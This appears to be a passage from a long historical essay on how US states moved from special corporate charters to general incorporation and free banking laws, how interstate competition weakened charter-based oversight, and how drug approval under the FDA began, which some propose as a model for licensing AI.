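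By Hilt's count, Democrats controlled both houses in 48 percent of the cases when a state passed its general law, but that figure means little unless we know how often they controlled both houses in other years. The constitutional bans on special charters are better evidence. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in a 1933 Supreme Court dissent that states would not have adopted them without a real dread of special privilege. But Americans had complained about charters for decades before the bans began in the 1840s, so anger alone does not explain their timing.

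**State debts.** Wallis, who has developed this argument with Naomi Lamoreaux, thinks a financial crisis turned the anger into reform. *The Political Economy of Corporate Charters* (Cohn 2010) summarises the reasoning. Voters far from a planned canal didn't want to pay taxes for it, so states borrowed money to invest in chartered canal, railway and bank companies, and expected fees and dividends to cover the loans. Taxpayers would owe something only if the companies failed. By 1841, the states owed $198 million, $170 million of it for such projects. After the financial panic of 1837 and a second wave of bank failures in 1839, several states could not pay. Voters blamed the close ties between legislators and chartered companies, which new constitutions cut by requiring general laws.

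The dates partly support this. Cohn lists nine states and territories that defaulted. Five of them (Louisiana, Illinois, Michigan, Maryland and Indiana) put general incorporation into their constitutions between 1845 and 1851, and so did New York and Ohio, which narrowly avoided default. But Pennsylvania, which had the largest debt of any state, waited until 1873. Arkansas waited until 1868, Mississippi until 1890 and Florida until 1900. Cohn suggests that southern politicians persuaded voters to blame dishonest bank promoters rather than the charter system, which may explain the delay in these three states.

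Cohn also tests the argument statistically, by estimating how much each factor multiplies the chance that a state without general incorporation will adopt it in the next year. Default roughly doubled that chance, but there were so few defaults that the result could easily be luck (p = 0.13). Larger debts also made adoption more likely. That result was statistically significant, but the effect had disappeared by about 1860, and another 33 states adopted general incorporation after that.

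Butler argues that state legislators stopped selling special charters once businesses could buy them from other states. Each legislature had held a monopoly because companies had to incorporate where they operated. Railways then created a national market, and Butler reads the Supreme Court's 1869 decision in *Paul v. Virginia* as preventing states from excluding companies chartered elsewhere. Small states could now attract companies with general laws that made incorporation easy, and special charters lost their value.

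This reading of the case is generous, because the Court upheld Virginia's power to require a licence from out-of-state insurers, and Butler's interpretation depends on what the opinion said about interstate commerce. The case also came too late to explain the first general laws, which 27 states and territories had by 1860. Butler replies that those early laws offered firms charters inferior to special ones, and that no legislature gave up the power to sell special charters until competition forced it to. Iowa's very liberal law of 1847 is a weak counterexample, because the state's constitution had banned special charters a year earlier and its legislators had little left to protect.

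Cohn combines debt and competition in a "tipping" model. A legislature adopts general incorporation when the benefits exceed what it would lose, mainly the income and favours it gets from special charters. In the model, no state wants to move first. The debt crisis then makes special charters less profitable in the worst-hit states and increases pressure from voters there, so those states adopt general incorporation. Their neighbours then risk losing businesses to them and have more reason to follow, until every state has switched.

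Cohn tests the model on 44 states between 1840 and 1915. A state was about six times as likely to adopt a general incorporation law in a given year once its first neighbour had done so. States with more manufacturers were also more likely to adopt one, but the number in neighbouring states made no clear difference. Cohn concludes that legislators feared losing local firms and were not trying to attract new ones.

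This evidence has several problems. Cohn mostly uses the dates of constitutional provisions rather than those of the first general laws, so New York appears in 1846 and the model is built on the false premise that no state had general incorporation before 1837. Nineteen of the 44 states adopted general incorporation when they joined the Union, before they had a state legislature with charters to sell. A state with many manufacturers may also have changed its law because those firms lobbied for it, not because they might leave.

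The biggest problem is that the model relies on competition to keep the process going after the debt crisis faded, but its own estimates show competition fading at nearly the same time. In Cohn's estimates, the effect of a first neighbour adopting general incorporation shrinks by about 9 percent a year, so a sixfold effect in 1840 is gone by about 1860. On a second measure, the share of neighbours with general incorporation, the effect lasts until the late 1860s.

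Competition between states could even delay a general law. In 1860, the five eastern states without one were Maine, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Delaware and South Carolina. All but South Carolina were small states near larger commercial rivals. By 1840, the states that would still lack a general law in 1860 had granted about 1.2 business charters per thousand residents, compared with 0.5 in the other states. Hilt suggests that small states granted special charters freely to keep businesses from leaving, which reduced demand for a general law. The comparison covers only 29 states, and the link becomes too weak to be sure of once Hilt accounts for the states' size and location.

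These causes seem to have mattered at different times. Trade disruption and war prompted the first laws, and the debt crisis turned an old complaint about privilege into constitutional bans on special charters in the 1840s and early 1850s. Competition among states probably mattered more for how permissive the laws later became, as when New Jersey sought to attract out-of-state companies at the end of the century. The historian Lawrence Friedman adds that special charters took up too much of legislators' time. Delegates to constitutional conventions complained about this, though New York's legislature granted only nine manufacturing charters in the six years before its 1846 constitution.

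### The change in Europe

Britain, France and Prussia also moved from individual permission to general rules, but through national legislation. British promoters needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament until 1844, when Parliament let most companies incorporate by registering. Shareholders in these companies remained liable for company debts until an 1855 act offered limited liability to companies with at least 25 shareholders. Railways still needed their own acts because they had to take land. In France, the government had to authorise each *société anonyme*, the French form of corporation, until an 1867 law removed the requirement for most businesses. Many French firms had avoided this requirement by forming partnerships with tradable shares. Prussia required state approval for each joint-stock company until the Prussian-led North German Confederation abolished the rule in 1870. Competition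 may have played a part here too. An 1862 treaty let British companies operate in France, where local firms still needed authorisation. Cohn notes that Wallis and two co-authors see rivalry between Britain and France as one cause of the two countries' reforms.

### What changed for businesses and legislators

General laws allowed many more people to form a corporation without political help. In the early 1840s, about 30 percent of Americans lived in a state or territory with a general law for manufacturers. By 1860, more than 90 percent did, though this includes enslaved people and others who could not use the laws. Companies that incorporated under New York's 1811 act were smaller on average than those with special charters, which suggests that the act helped firms with less money and influence. General laws also gave promoters control over the document itself. *Why Charters* (2025) explains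 that promoters wrote their own certificates under these laws.

It is harder to say how much total access increased. Some states without a general law granted special charters to almost anyone who asked, so simply comparing states with and without general laws would probably understate the laws' effect. A general law also needs a government able to enforce it. China passed a modern corporation law in 1904, but for decades few businesses used it. *The Modern State and the Rise of the Business Corporation* (Zhang and Morley, 2023) argues that investors would not pool money with strangers until the state could enforce the same rules for all of them.

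The effect of general incorporation laws on corruption depended on whether a state also banned special charters. Where it did, legislators no longer had charters to sell. In states with both systems, a promoter could still gain a tax exemption or a higher capital limit by winning over the legislature, so bribery remained possible. Historians disagree about how common corruption was. Hurst doubted that it was widespread, while Butler sees lobbying, vote-trading and bribery as normal features of the system. None of these studies measures bribery before and after a ban, and Hamill stopped counting a state's special charters once its ban took effect.

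## Free banking: general rules for a risky business

Many general incorporation laws left out banks, whose failures could ruin people who had never chosen to deal with them. Between 1837 and 1860, however, eighteen states passed general laws for banking, known as free banking laws. Anyone who met the conditions could start a bank and issue paper money without approval from a legislature or an official.

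Each banknote was a promise to pay its holder gold or silver coin (specie) on demand. A bank lent its notes to a merchant, who paid a farmer, who paid a labourer, so whoever held a note when the bank failed might never have heard of the bank's owners. The National Monetary Commission's history *Safety-Fund Banking System in New York* cites a state senate committee of 1849 that called noteholders "involuntary creditors" for this reason. The committee thought depositors needed less protection because they had chosen their bank. Dwyer (1996), in *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States*, describes how a group of Wisconsin banks decided in 1861 to stop accepting ten banks' notes at face value. They announced this only after some employers had paid wages in those notes, and a riot followed.

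### The laws of Michigan and New York

Michigan passed the first free banking law in March 1837, basing it on a bill that New York's legislators were still debating. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Green v. Graves* (1844) sets out the procedure. At least twelve landowners living in a county applied to its treasurer and clerk, stating the bank's location and its capital, which had to be between $50,000 and $300,000. The two officials had to advertise the application in a local newspaper for thirty days, and then the organisers sold shares. The shareholders became a corporation once they had complied with the act.

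Before issuing notes, the bank had to deposit security with the state and have a bank commissioner sign the notes. The security could be mortgages on Michigan land or personal bonds, which were written guarantees from landowners in the state. The commissioners could inspect a bank, order it to stop business, or place it under a receiver, who sold its assets to pay its creditors. But organisers filed applications with the county and did not have to tell the commissioners, who sometimes discovered a bank only after its notes were in circulation.

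New York's act of April 1838 gave the state much tighter control over the notes themselves. An individual or association with at least $100,000 of paid-in capital chose the bank's name, location and lifespan. The bank then gave the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, securities that could be bonds of the United States, New York or any other state the comptroller approved, or certain mortgages. In return, the comptroller registered and countersigned notes of equal value, which the bank's officers signed and put into circulation. The bank collected the interest on its bonds as long as it redeemed its notes. If it refused to pay a noteholder in gold or silver coin and still had not paid after ten days' notice, the comptroller could sell the securities and pay noteholders from the proceeds.

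In one respect, this was stricter than the regime for New York's chartered banks. Those banks paid into a safety fund that covered the debts of failed members, but until 1843 no official registered how many notes each bank printed. Two Buffalo banks that failed in 1840 and 1841 had issued about $250,000 more than the law allowed, and the fund had to redeem even the illegal notes. The legislature then made the chartered banks get their notes from the comptroller too.

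### What the security was worth

A deposit of bonds protected noteholders only if the bonds would sell for as much as the notes promised. Dwyer gives an example of what could happen if a state counted bonds at face value, the sum printed on them, when they traded for less. The first column below follows that example, and the second applies a market-price rule to the same bonds.

| | State counts bonds at face value | State counts bonds at market price |
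|---|---|---|
| Promoter pays for the bonds | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| State hands over notes | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Public gives 90 cents per dollar of notes | $90,000 | $72,000 |
| Promoter's result on leaving town | $10,000 gain | $8,000 loss |
| Noteholders recover per dollar of notes | 80 cents | $1 |

Under the face-value rule, the promoter can borrow $80,000 for a few weeks, buy the bonds, spend the notes at a 10 percent discount for $90,000, repay the loan and disappear with about $10,000. That money comes from the noteholders, who get back only $80,000 when the state sells the bonds. The discount reflects their wariness of a new bank, but it is too small to protect them.

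When bonds are counted at market price, a promoter can no longer profit by issuing notes and abandoning the bank. At best, if the public accepted the notes at full value, the promoter would break even. To make money, the promoter has to keep the bank open and collect the interest, which on $100,000 of 6 percent bonds is $6,000 a year.

Bonds accepted at market price could still lose value later. If these bonds dropped to $60,000, the typical law required the owner to add $20,000 of security or withdraw $20,000 of notes. If the owner could do neither, the state closed the bank and the noteholders got 75 cents on the dollar.

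New York counted bonds at face value until 1840, when it switched to face value or market price, whichever was lower. Dwyer reports that later researchers found that every other state they checked also used the lower of the two.

### Michigan's collapse

Michigan's promoters often didn't need to buy bonds. They could instead offer a friend's personal guarantee, which cost nothing, or land, which could be appraised during a boom at far more than it would fetch at auction. Property prices in Detroit and the larger towns later fell by 80 or 90 percent.

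In May 1837, two months after Michigan's act passed, New York's banks stopped paying out gold and silver coin during a national panic, and in June the Michigan legislature let the state's banks do the same. Organisers could then open a bank and issue notes without having to redeem them, which removed the main check on bad banks. In December the legislature ended this exemption for new banks and stopped accepting personal bonds.

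The state had nine banks in January 1837, eighteen in December, forty by the following February and nine again in September 1839. These figures are estimates, because the commissioners could not be sure how many banks had opened. They complained of having to search for banks in places remote from any trade. Such places were supposedly home only to wildcats, and "wildcat bank" became the name for a reckless one. At the Jackson County Bank, a teller showed the commissioners nine boxes that were supposed to hold $1,000 each in silver, and opened one that was full of half dollars. A commissioner opened the other eight and found a layer of silver over lead and nails in seven of them, and over broken window glass in the eighth.

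Dwyer estimates that noteholders lost 30 to 60 percent of the notes' face value. The range is wide because nobody knows how many notes the banks issued. The total loss was about $1.2 million, which is 60 percent of the $2 million in notes still outstanding in late 1839, or 30 percent of the $4 million the banks may have issued altogether.

Dove, Pecquet and Thies (2014), in *The Michigan Free Bank Experience*, blame the state for much of this. They count only about a dozen wildcat banks, all closed within a year. From receivers' reports, they calculate that about half of the banks in receivership had enough assets to repay their debts in full, and that the rest could have repaid an average of 54 cents on the dollar. On these figures, noteholders would have lost only about $350,000 if the receivers had been able to finish their work.

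In 1842 Michigan's legislature annulled the banking act, and two years later the state's highest court held that it had never been valid. The state constitution required a two-thirds vote of both houses for any "act of incorporation". The judges read this as requiring a separate vote on each corporation, which a general law could not satisfy. Borrowers no longer had to repay the failed banks, and the remaining notes became worthless. One of the judges, Alpheus Felch, had voted against the act as a legislator and later inspected the banks as a commissioner.

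The estimate of $350,000 is probably too low. Dove and colleagues assume, optimistically by their own account, that receivers would have recovered a third of the value of even the "bad" assets. Much of the security was land that hardly anyone was buying. The episode shows that an invalid general law can be more dangerous than an invalid charter, since one ruling undid every bank formed under the law.

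### New York's early losses and later record

New York's system also began badly. By 1846, twenty-nine free banks had failed in about seven years, compared with eleven chartered banks in sixteen years, although the state had roughly equal numbers of each. The comptroller calculated that holders of insolvent free banks' notes had lost nearly 39 percent of the notes' value. For chartered banks, the loss was 20 to 25 percent, and it fell on people who sold their notes at a discount before the safety fund could redeem them.

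The main cause was the list of securities the law accepted. When the comptroller had to sell the securities that failed banks had deposited, Indiana and Illinois bonds brought about 49 percent of their face value and mortgages 68 percent, while New York's own bonds brought 93 percent. Legislators stopped accepting other states' bonds, and eventually mortgages. The 1846 constitution gave noteholders first claim on a failed bank's assets, and from 1850 it made shareholders liable for new debts up to the value of their shares.

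After that, losses almost disappeared. Noteholders lost 4 percent of the value of all free bank notes in 1842 and 0.4 percent in 1848, and never again as much as 0.1 percent in a year. Dwyer compares this to what people lose by misplacing their money.

Some owners profited within the rules while doing little banking. An 1840 law let banks buy back their own notes in New York City or Albany at a discount of half a percent. In 1850, a senate committee found twenty-five free banks with $1.6 million of capital between them and only $80,000 in loans. They made money by issuing notes, buying them back at the discount and issuing them again. A legislature granting charters one at a time might have refused such applicants. Under the general law, the remedy was to change the terms for every bank, which legislators did in 1851 by halving the permitted discount.

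Choosing bankers individually did not guarantee honest ones, though. The Canal Bank of Albany, a chartered bank, failed in 1848 after its cashier secretly took its money. Edwin Croswell, one of the commissioners who had distributed the bank's shares when it opened, owed it more than the law allowed all of its directors combined to borrow.

Michigan and New York both let anyone who met the conditions open a bank, so open entry alone cannot explain why Michigan's system collapsed within two years while New York's lasted until the Civil War. New York kept control of the notes, accepted better security and corrected its law when the law failed. But New York was also an old commercial state, while Michigan was a frontier state in the middle of a land crash, so these two cases are not enough to determine how much of the difference came from the law.

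### How often free banks failed

Historians long treated Michigan as typical. Bray Hammond, whose 1957 history shaped the standard view, thought people in states that banned banking were better off than those in Michigan, Wisconsin, Indiana and Illinois. In *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era*, Rolnick and Weber (1983) tested this view against state auditors' reports on 709 free banks. They counted a bank as failed only if its noteholders got less than face value, since many banks closed and paid everyone.

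| State and period | Free banks | Closed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1838–63 | 449 | 160 (36%) | 34 (8%) |
| Wisconsin, 1852–63 | 140 | 79 (56%) | 37 (26%) |
| Indiana, 1852–63 | 104 | 89 (86%) | 24 (31%) |
| Minnesota, 1858–62 | 16 | 11 (69%) | 9 (56%) |

The failure percentages leave out 31 banks, mostly in Indiana, with no record of what noteholders received. Overall, 15 percent of the banks failed, but New York accounts for most of the sample, and the rate in the other three states combined was 30 percent. *Free Bank Failures* (Jaremski 2010) covers more of the country and finds that almost 30 percent of 872 free banks failed. The newer figures support Rolnick and Weber's point that most free banks paid their noteholders in full, but that failure rate is still worrying for a business that supplies people's money.

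Fraud seems to explain few of the later failures. In *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures* (1982), Rolnick and Weber show that most failures came when bond prices were falling. Illinois and Wisconsin banks held large amounts of southern states' bonds, whose prices collapsed at the start of the Civil War. About 87 percent of Illinois's free banks closed. Noteholders of a typical failed bank lost about 22 percent in Illinois and 7 percent in Wisconsin.

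Dwyer suggests that the rule adopted to stop fraud may have led the banks to these bonds. When a state counted bonds at the lower of face value and market price, a bank that paid $110 for a very safe $100 bond could issue only $100 in notes against it. Bonds trading at or below face value supported more notes per dollar spent, and they were often riskier. Jaremski concludes that the underlying problem was tying notes to bonds. Every bank had to hold the same few kinds of asset, so a fall in the price of those assets threatened many banks at once.

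Bank owners still had some choice over how risky their portfolios were. *Bank failures in banking panics* finds that banks with riskier portfolios before a panic were more likely to fail in it, and that their noteholders lost more. A regulator reviewing individual banks might have noticed those portfolios, but it might also have approved them, since few people in the 1850s expected a war to destroy the value of state bonds.

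The laws also protected noteholders but not depositors. That made sense in 1840, when New York's banks held only $16 million in deposits. By 1860, deposits had grown more than sevenfold and were several times larger than the note issue. When depositors demanded specie in the panic of 1857, the banks held about one dollar of it for every eight they owed to depositors and noteholders, and had to stop paying. The note rules had improved over twenty years, but most of the risk had moved to deposits, which those rules did not cover.

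### The return of individual judgement

Congress ended free banking in 1865 by taxing state banknotes out of existence. Dwyer finds no sign that voters in the free banking states had asked for this. During the Civil War, Congress had already created a system of national banks, borrowing much from the state laws. Organisers who met the conditions deposited federal bonds and received notes in return. Under the *National Currency Act* of 1863, a new federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, kept the plates for printing the notes in fireproof vaults.

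The National Bank Act of 1864, which replaced the 1863 law, also required the Comptroller to check each bank before it opened, including how much capital the shareholders had actually paid in and who the directors were. This duty remains in the U.S. Code's *Comptroller to determine if association can commence business*. He could also refuse to let a bank open if he had reason to suppose that its founders had formed it for anything but the law's "legitimate objects". Michigan's commissioners had been unable to stop a bank before its notes were in circulation. The ground for refusal was narrow on paper, but it depended on what the Comptroller suspected rather than on a test that applicants could check for themselves.

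States went further. A 1923 Washington State law required the state's banking supervisor to investigate the character and fitness of a new bank's organisers and to decide whether the neighbourhood offered "a reasonable promise of adequate support" for another bank. Congress adopted a similar test in the Banking Act of 1935, after the bank failures of the early 1930s and the creation of federal deposit insurance. Before a new bank could get insurance, federal officials had to consider its capital, its likely earnings, the character of its managers, and the convenience and needs of the community. Officials could now turn away an honest, well-funded group because its town had enough banks.

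Deposit insurance gave the government a financial reason to judge each applicant, including who would run the bank, because the insurer would have to pay for the bank's mistakes. New York had learned this with its safety fund. The eleven chartered banks that failed between 1840 and 1842 had paid $86,279 into the fund, and their debts cost it more than $2.5 million. The surviving banks paid for these losses until their charters expired, the last of them in 1866. Under the free banking law, by contrast, a bank's own securities backed its notes, and the state promised only to sell them.

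*"Special," Vestigial, or Visionary?* (Hockett and Omarova, 2016) points out that American banks are still regulated much as all corporations once were. A bank's charter is a conditional privilege, and the bank may do only the kinds of business the law lists and must meet strict capital rules. By contrast, almost anyone can form an ordinary company by filing papers. The paper explains the difference by comparing a bank to a franchise, in which the public lends private owners its powers and its backing and can set terms in return.

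Bank licensing today combines published conditions with individual judgement. Capital requirements and limits on what a bank may do can apply to every bank, and applicants can check them in advance. A manager's honesty or the soundness of a business plan is harder to measure, so officials judge those case by case.

The needs test is harder to defend because a second sound bank in a small town mainly harms the first one, whereas a risky bank can harm its depositors and its insurer. Officials who reject the second bank to prevent failures also protect the first from competition. The same kind of scarcity had made New York's bank charters worth bribing for.

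## What general incorporation did to oversight

Banking officials eventually went back to judging applicants one at a time. But between about 1875 and 1930, states dropped nearly all the charter limits on most other companies. Those limits had been a state's main way of controlling a corporation, and other kinds of regulation took decades to replace them.

### Supervision by charter

A company could do only what its charter allowed. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation has "only those properties which the charter of its creation confers upon it". If a company chartered to make glass lent money, it was acting *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, and a court could refuse to enforce the loans. Anyone dealing with a company therefore had a reason to read its charter first, which saved the state some enforcement work.

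A state's attorney general could ask a court to declare a company's charter forfeit for serious breaches. In 1890, New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of the North River Sugar Refining Company, which had handed control of its business to a trust that ran most of the country's sugar refineries. Forfeiture closed the company, so it was no use against minor offences.

Legislatures also changed charters they had already granted. *Corporations and American Democracy* (Lamoreaux and Novak, 2017) gives several early examples. Pennsylvania's assembly repealed the Bank of North America's charter in 1785 and later granted the bank a new one on stricter terms. Virginia's legislature amended the 1804 charter of the Richmond James River Company to exempt small boats from tolls after Virginians complained about the company.

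The *Dartmouth College* decision threatened this practice. New Hampshire had tried to take control of the college by rewriting its charter, and the Supreme Court held that a charter was a contract that a state could not change on its own. Legislatures soon got around the ruling by reserving the power to amend or repeal new charters, so a company that accepted its charter had agreed in advance to later changes. The Court also came to read charters narrowly. In the *Charles River Bridge* case, it let Massachusetts charter a new bridge next to one whose owners claimed an exclusive right to collect tolls.

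### What open incorporation changed

After states began to let anyone incorporate, they still supervised companies through their charters, because the early general laws kept many of the old limits on capital, debt and how long a company could exist. Justice Louis Brandeis added, in a 1933 dissent reprinted in the Federalist Society's *Louis K Liggett Co v Lee* (2024), that courts read a company's powers strictly and that one company could not own shares in another.

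General laws still weakened the older tools of oversight. Founders now wrote their own statement of purpose, and once the law allowed "any lawful purpose", few of a company's acts could be *ultra vires*. A company with an unlimited life never had to ask the legislature to renew its charter. The legislature's reserved power to amend charters became stronger in one respect, since a single amendment could change the terms for every company formed under a general law. But in states that had banned special acts, legislators could no longer tighten the terms for one company they distrusted.

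Legislatures could not loosen the terms for one company either, even if it had good economic reasons to exceed a limit. Before the bans, businesses had avoided strict general laws by asking for special charters. Fewer than a dozen companies used Pennsylvania's 1849 general law for manufacturers in its first five years, while in 1855 alone the legislature passed 196 private bills to charter business corporations or amend their charters. By the 1880s, a large manufacturer in a state with a ban could instead get a charter from a state with a looser law.

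### New Jersey and Delaware

Companies seldom incorporated outside their home states before the last quarter of the nineteenth century. New Jersey's general law of 1875 made out-of-state incorporation easy. Butler explains that founders could live and do business anywhere, as long as the company kept an office and an agent in New Jersey. The law set no limit on a company's capital. The state added an annual tax a few years later, but the rate was low and depended on the company's capital stock, so a company could predict its bill.

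In 1888 and 1889, New Jersey went further and let corporations own shares in other corporations. In most states, a company could acquire a rival only if the rival's shareholders dissolved it and sold its assets, but a New Jersey company could buy the rival's shares. James Dill, a New York lawyer who lobbied for the 1889 changes, founded a business that advertised New Jersey's advantages and did the paperwork for out-of-state clients. The sugar trust reorganised as a New Jersey corporation in 1891, the year after New York's courts dissolved North River. In 1896, New Jersey brought its rules together in a revised general act.

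The effect was clearest in the merger wave at the end of the decade. In the first seven months of 1899, founders organised 1,336 companies under New Jersey law, with more than $2 billion of authorised capital between them. By 1904 the seven largest trusts in the country, with a combined capitalisation of over $2.5 billion, were all New Jersey corporations.

Revenue from the monopoly New Jersey had given the Camden and Amboy Railroad let the state go without direct taxes every year from 1848 to the Civil War. The researcher Jerneck, quoted in Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, thinks politicians realized that if they gave up control of corporations, they could tax them to pay for public services.

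The charter business's earnings are harder to establish. Butler cites an 1894 estimate that taxes and fees from companies operating mainly in New York paid for almost all of New Jersey's state budget. The estimate comes from William Cook, a lawyer and scathing critic of the trade in charters, and is probably too high. By Butler's account, out-of-state companies brought in little before 1888, so their share would have had to grow to nearly the whole budget in about six years.

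Other states saw that they were losing money to New Jersey. New York removed its cap on capital in 1890. In 1892, its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have incorporated there. In 1899, the state comptroller was still complaining about large corporations that had their headquarters in New York and only "a nominal office elsewhere". New York revised its law again in 1901.

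New Jersey then tried to restore some limits. Its voters, alarmed by the giant companies the state was chartering, elected Woodrow Wilson as governor in 1910. In 1913 Wilson got the legislature to pass seven antitrust acts, known as the Seven Sisters, that largely undid the changes of the late 1880s. New companies went to Delaware, which charged lower taxes and had copied much of New Jersey's earlier law in 1899, some of it almost word for word. A Delaware court had ruled in 1900 that the state's judges should follow New Jersey's precedents, so companies knew how Delaware's courts would interpret the Delaware law.

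New Jersey's revenue from charters plunged, and the legislature repealed the 1913 acts in 1917, but the business did not come back. Delaware had offered nearly the same law at a lower price since 1899 without attracting many companies, so the acts look like the main reason companies moved there. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (1989) instead links Delaware's rise to changes in New Jersey's economic structure. The two explanations may be compatible, since a state that depended less on charter fees could better afford to regulate.

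### Brandeis and his critics

In *Liggett*, owners of chain stores challenged a Florida tax that rose with the number of stores they ran. Brandeis thought the tax was constitutional. He argued that Americans had long kept corporations small on purpose, and that Florida could use a tax to do the same. He described competition among the states as a race "not of diligence but of laxity." In his account, the leading industrial states removed their limits because companies could escape them by incorporating in smaller states that wanted the revenue, not because lawmakers thought the limits were bad.

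There is good evidence for the motive. New York's governor and comptroller both worried openly about losing companies to New Jersey, and Massachusetts officials gave the same reason for loosening their state's law in 1903. But the dates Brandeis collected suggest that the race was slow:

| State | Last general cap on a company's capital | Year removed |
|---|---|---|
| New York | $5 million | 1890 |
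| Massachusetts | $1 million | 1899 (1903 for some businesses) |
| Pennsylvania | $1 million ($5 million for iron and steel) | 1905 |
| New Hampshire | $5 million | 1919 |
| Michigan | $50 million | 1921 |

Missouri kept its cap until 1927, and Texas still had one for some companies when Brandeis was writing. If competition forced states to give up their limits, it took more than thirty years to do so in some of them. Lamoreaux and Novak also think the race was less intense than people usually assume. Only a small state could cut its fees and still collect enough to matter to its budget, so many states never tried.

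Brandeis blamed the looser laws for the concentration of wealth. He cited research finding that 200 non-banking corporations directly controlled about a quarter of the nation's wealth, and that a few hundred people dominated them. These findings show that big companies had become powerful, but not that corporate law was the cause. Railways and mass production would have favoured large companies under any law, although letting one company own another made mergers easier. Two justices who also thought the tax was valid declined to rely on this history, noting that none of the lawyers had raised it.

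Later critics replied that competition had improved the law. The legal scholar Ralph Winter wrote that the country was "well rid of" the limits whose loss Brandeis regretted, such as those on capital and on owning shares. The historian Robert Hessen argued that Delaware won because competition had given it good rules and clear precedents, which benefited shareholders. On this view, investors will pay less for shares in a company whose home state lets managers cheat them, so managers who need to raise money should choose a state with laws that investors trust.

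West Virginia's experience partly supports this. The state let its corporations operate without keeping any records or agents there, which made fraud easier and their stocks and bonds harder to sell. It was still the second most popular state to incorporate in, because it was so cheap. Maine lost business for being too strict. Its highest court ruled in 1890 that shareholders could be liable if they had received stock from a company in return for overvalued property, and promoters went elsewhere even after the state raised its cap on capital and then removed it.

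The critics' best evidence is a study, cited by Butler, of companies that moved their incorporation to Delaware. It found that the move did not reduce shareholders' wealth and may have increased it. This is good evidence against the claim, made by many reformers in the 1970s, that Delaware helps managers exploit shareholders. But Brandeis was mostly worried about workers, independent shopkeepers and the power of corporations over government, and a law that benefits shareholders can still leave companies free to harm everyone else.

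### Did general rules weaken oversight?

General incorporation laws made charters less useful for supervision, but competition between states also contributed. States had restrictive general laws for decades, and most of the loosening came after companies could easily incorporate elsewhere. Special charters did not prevent this. When New York gave General Electric a special charter, the legislature copied New Jersey's terms. A state that decided every application individually would have faced the same choice between relaxing its terms and losing the company.

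In 1913, New Jersey's legislature still had the legal power to tighten the rules, but companies could now respond by reincorporating in Delaware. A reserved power clause does little to constrain a company that can give up its charter and get a better one in another state.

States kept power over what out-of-state companies did inside their borders. Butler reads *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) as opening every state to out-of-state corporations, but Lamoreaux and Novak stress that the Supreme Court denied those corporations the rights of citizens, in that case and again in 1888. A state could therefore refuse them entry for local business or set conditions. Texas expelled the Waters-Pierce company, an affiliate of Standard Oil, for breaking its antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld state antitrust laws in that case in 1900 and in many later ones. By 1929, every state had antitrust laws or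 constitutional provisions against monopoly except eight, which included Delaware and New Jersey.

Expelling a company from a state's market was in some ways more effective than forfeiture, because the company could not escape it by getting a new charter. But it also deprived the state's residents of what the company sold or the jobs it provided. By the 1920s, states found it hard to act against national companies without hurting their own economies, and they brought fewer cases. General incorporation, combined with competition between states, therefore weakened state oversight of large companies, though much less for small local ones that had no reason to incorporate elsewhere.

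### Did oversight move from entry to conduct?

States regulated companies' conduct long before they gave up control of entry. In 1849 Vermont required railroads to fence their lines and put cattle guards at farm crossings. Like today's state AI laws, this was a general rule that didn't require companies to apply for approval. One railroad argued that its 1843 charter protected it from later regulation, but in 1855 Vermont's highest court held that a charter did not exempt a company from general public safety laws.

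This kind of regulation expanded greatly as charters became less useful. States set up commissions to supervise railroads and later other utilities. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which regulated railroads, in 1887 and the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890. *Significant Trends in Modern Incorporation Statutes* (Rutledge, 1937) compares the federal and state governments in those four years to riders galloping off in opposite directions, because New Jersey was relaxing its corporation law while Congress was starting to regulate business. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 and passed the main securities laws in 1933 and 1934.

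Reformers also tried to restore control over entry at the national level. Bills in 1907 and 1937 would have used federal charters to regulate large interstate companies. Both failed, and incorporation remained a matter for the states. The new regulators pursued some of the same goals without controlling who could form a company.

Even after oversight shifted from entry to conduct, regulators sometimes still decided individual cases instead of applying general rules. Under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw the restructuring of the whole utility industry. An official who decides which subsidiaries a company must sell has at least as much discretion as a legislator drafting a charter.

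Some of the old limits also had no real successor. The Sherman Act forbade monopolisation and agreements in restraint of trade, but it did not cap a company's size. In 1931 the Aluminum Company of America still controlled essentially all of the domestic market for bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Watson (2026), in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, similarly argues that existing antitrust law is inadequate for today's large technology platforms, which set the rules of the markets they operate in. She notes that governments have reined in powerful corporations before, from the East India Company to AT&T, but her examples show that governments tend to act only once a company is already very powerful.

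### How long the gap lasted

The delay between losing the old controls and getting new ones depended on what the controls were for. It was shortest for railroads, which had almost no gap because legislatures kept governing them through special charters until commissions and federal regulation took over.

For mergers, the gap in oversight formally lasted about a year, from New Jersey's 1889 law to the Sherman Act, but in practice it lasted closer to fifteen. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to apply the act to the sugar trust's purchase of rival refineries because it held that manufacturing was not commerce. The great merger wave followed, and the Court did not order the break-up of a major New Jersey holding company, the Northern Securities Company, until 1904.

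Investors waited longest for federal protection. According to a law review article that Hamill cites, federal law had no role in companies' internal affairs until the Securities Act of 1933, 44 years after New Jersey's 1889 changes. State laws on selling securities, beginning with Kansas in 1911, protected some investors in the meantime, but a seller could often avoid them by working from another state.

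## Drug approval and the proposals to copy it for AI

Congress began regulating which medicines companies could sell while states were giving up control over who could form a company. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal officials could remove a bad medicine only after it reached the market. Today, a company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each new drug is safe and effective before selling it. People who want the government to license AI models often have this system in mind.

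### From notification to approval

In 1937, an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and the medicine killed about 100 people. The company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing ethanol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Congress then passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to an FDA history of the law. A company could therefore start selling a drug that the FDA had not examined.

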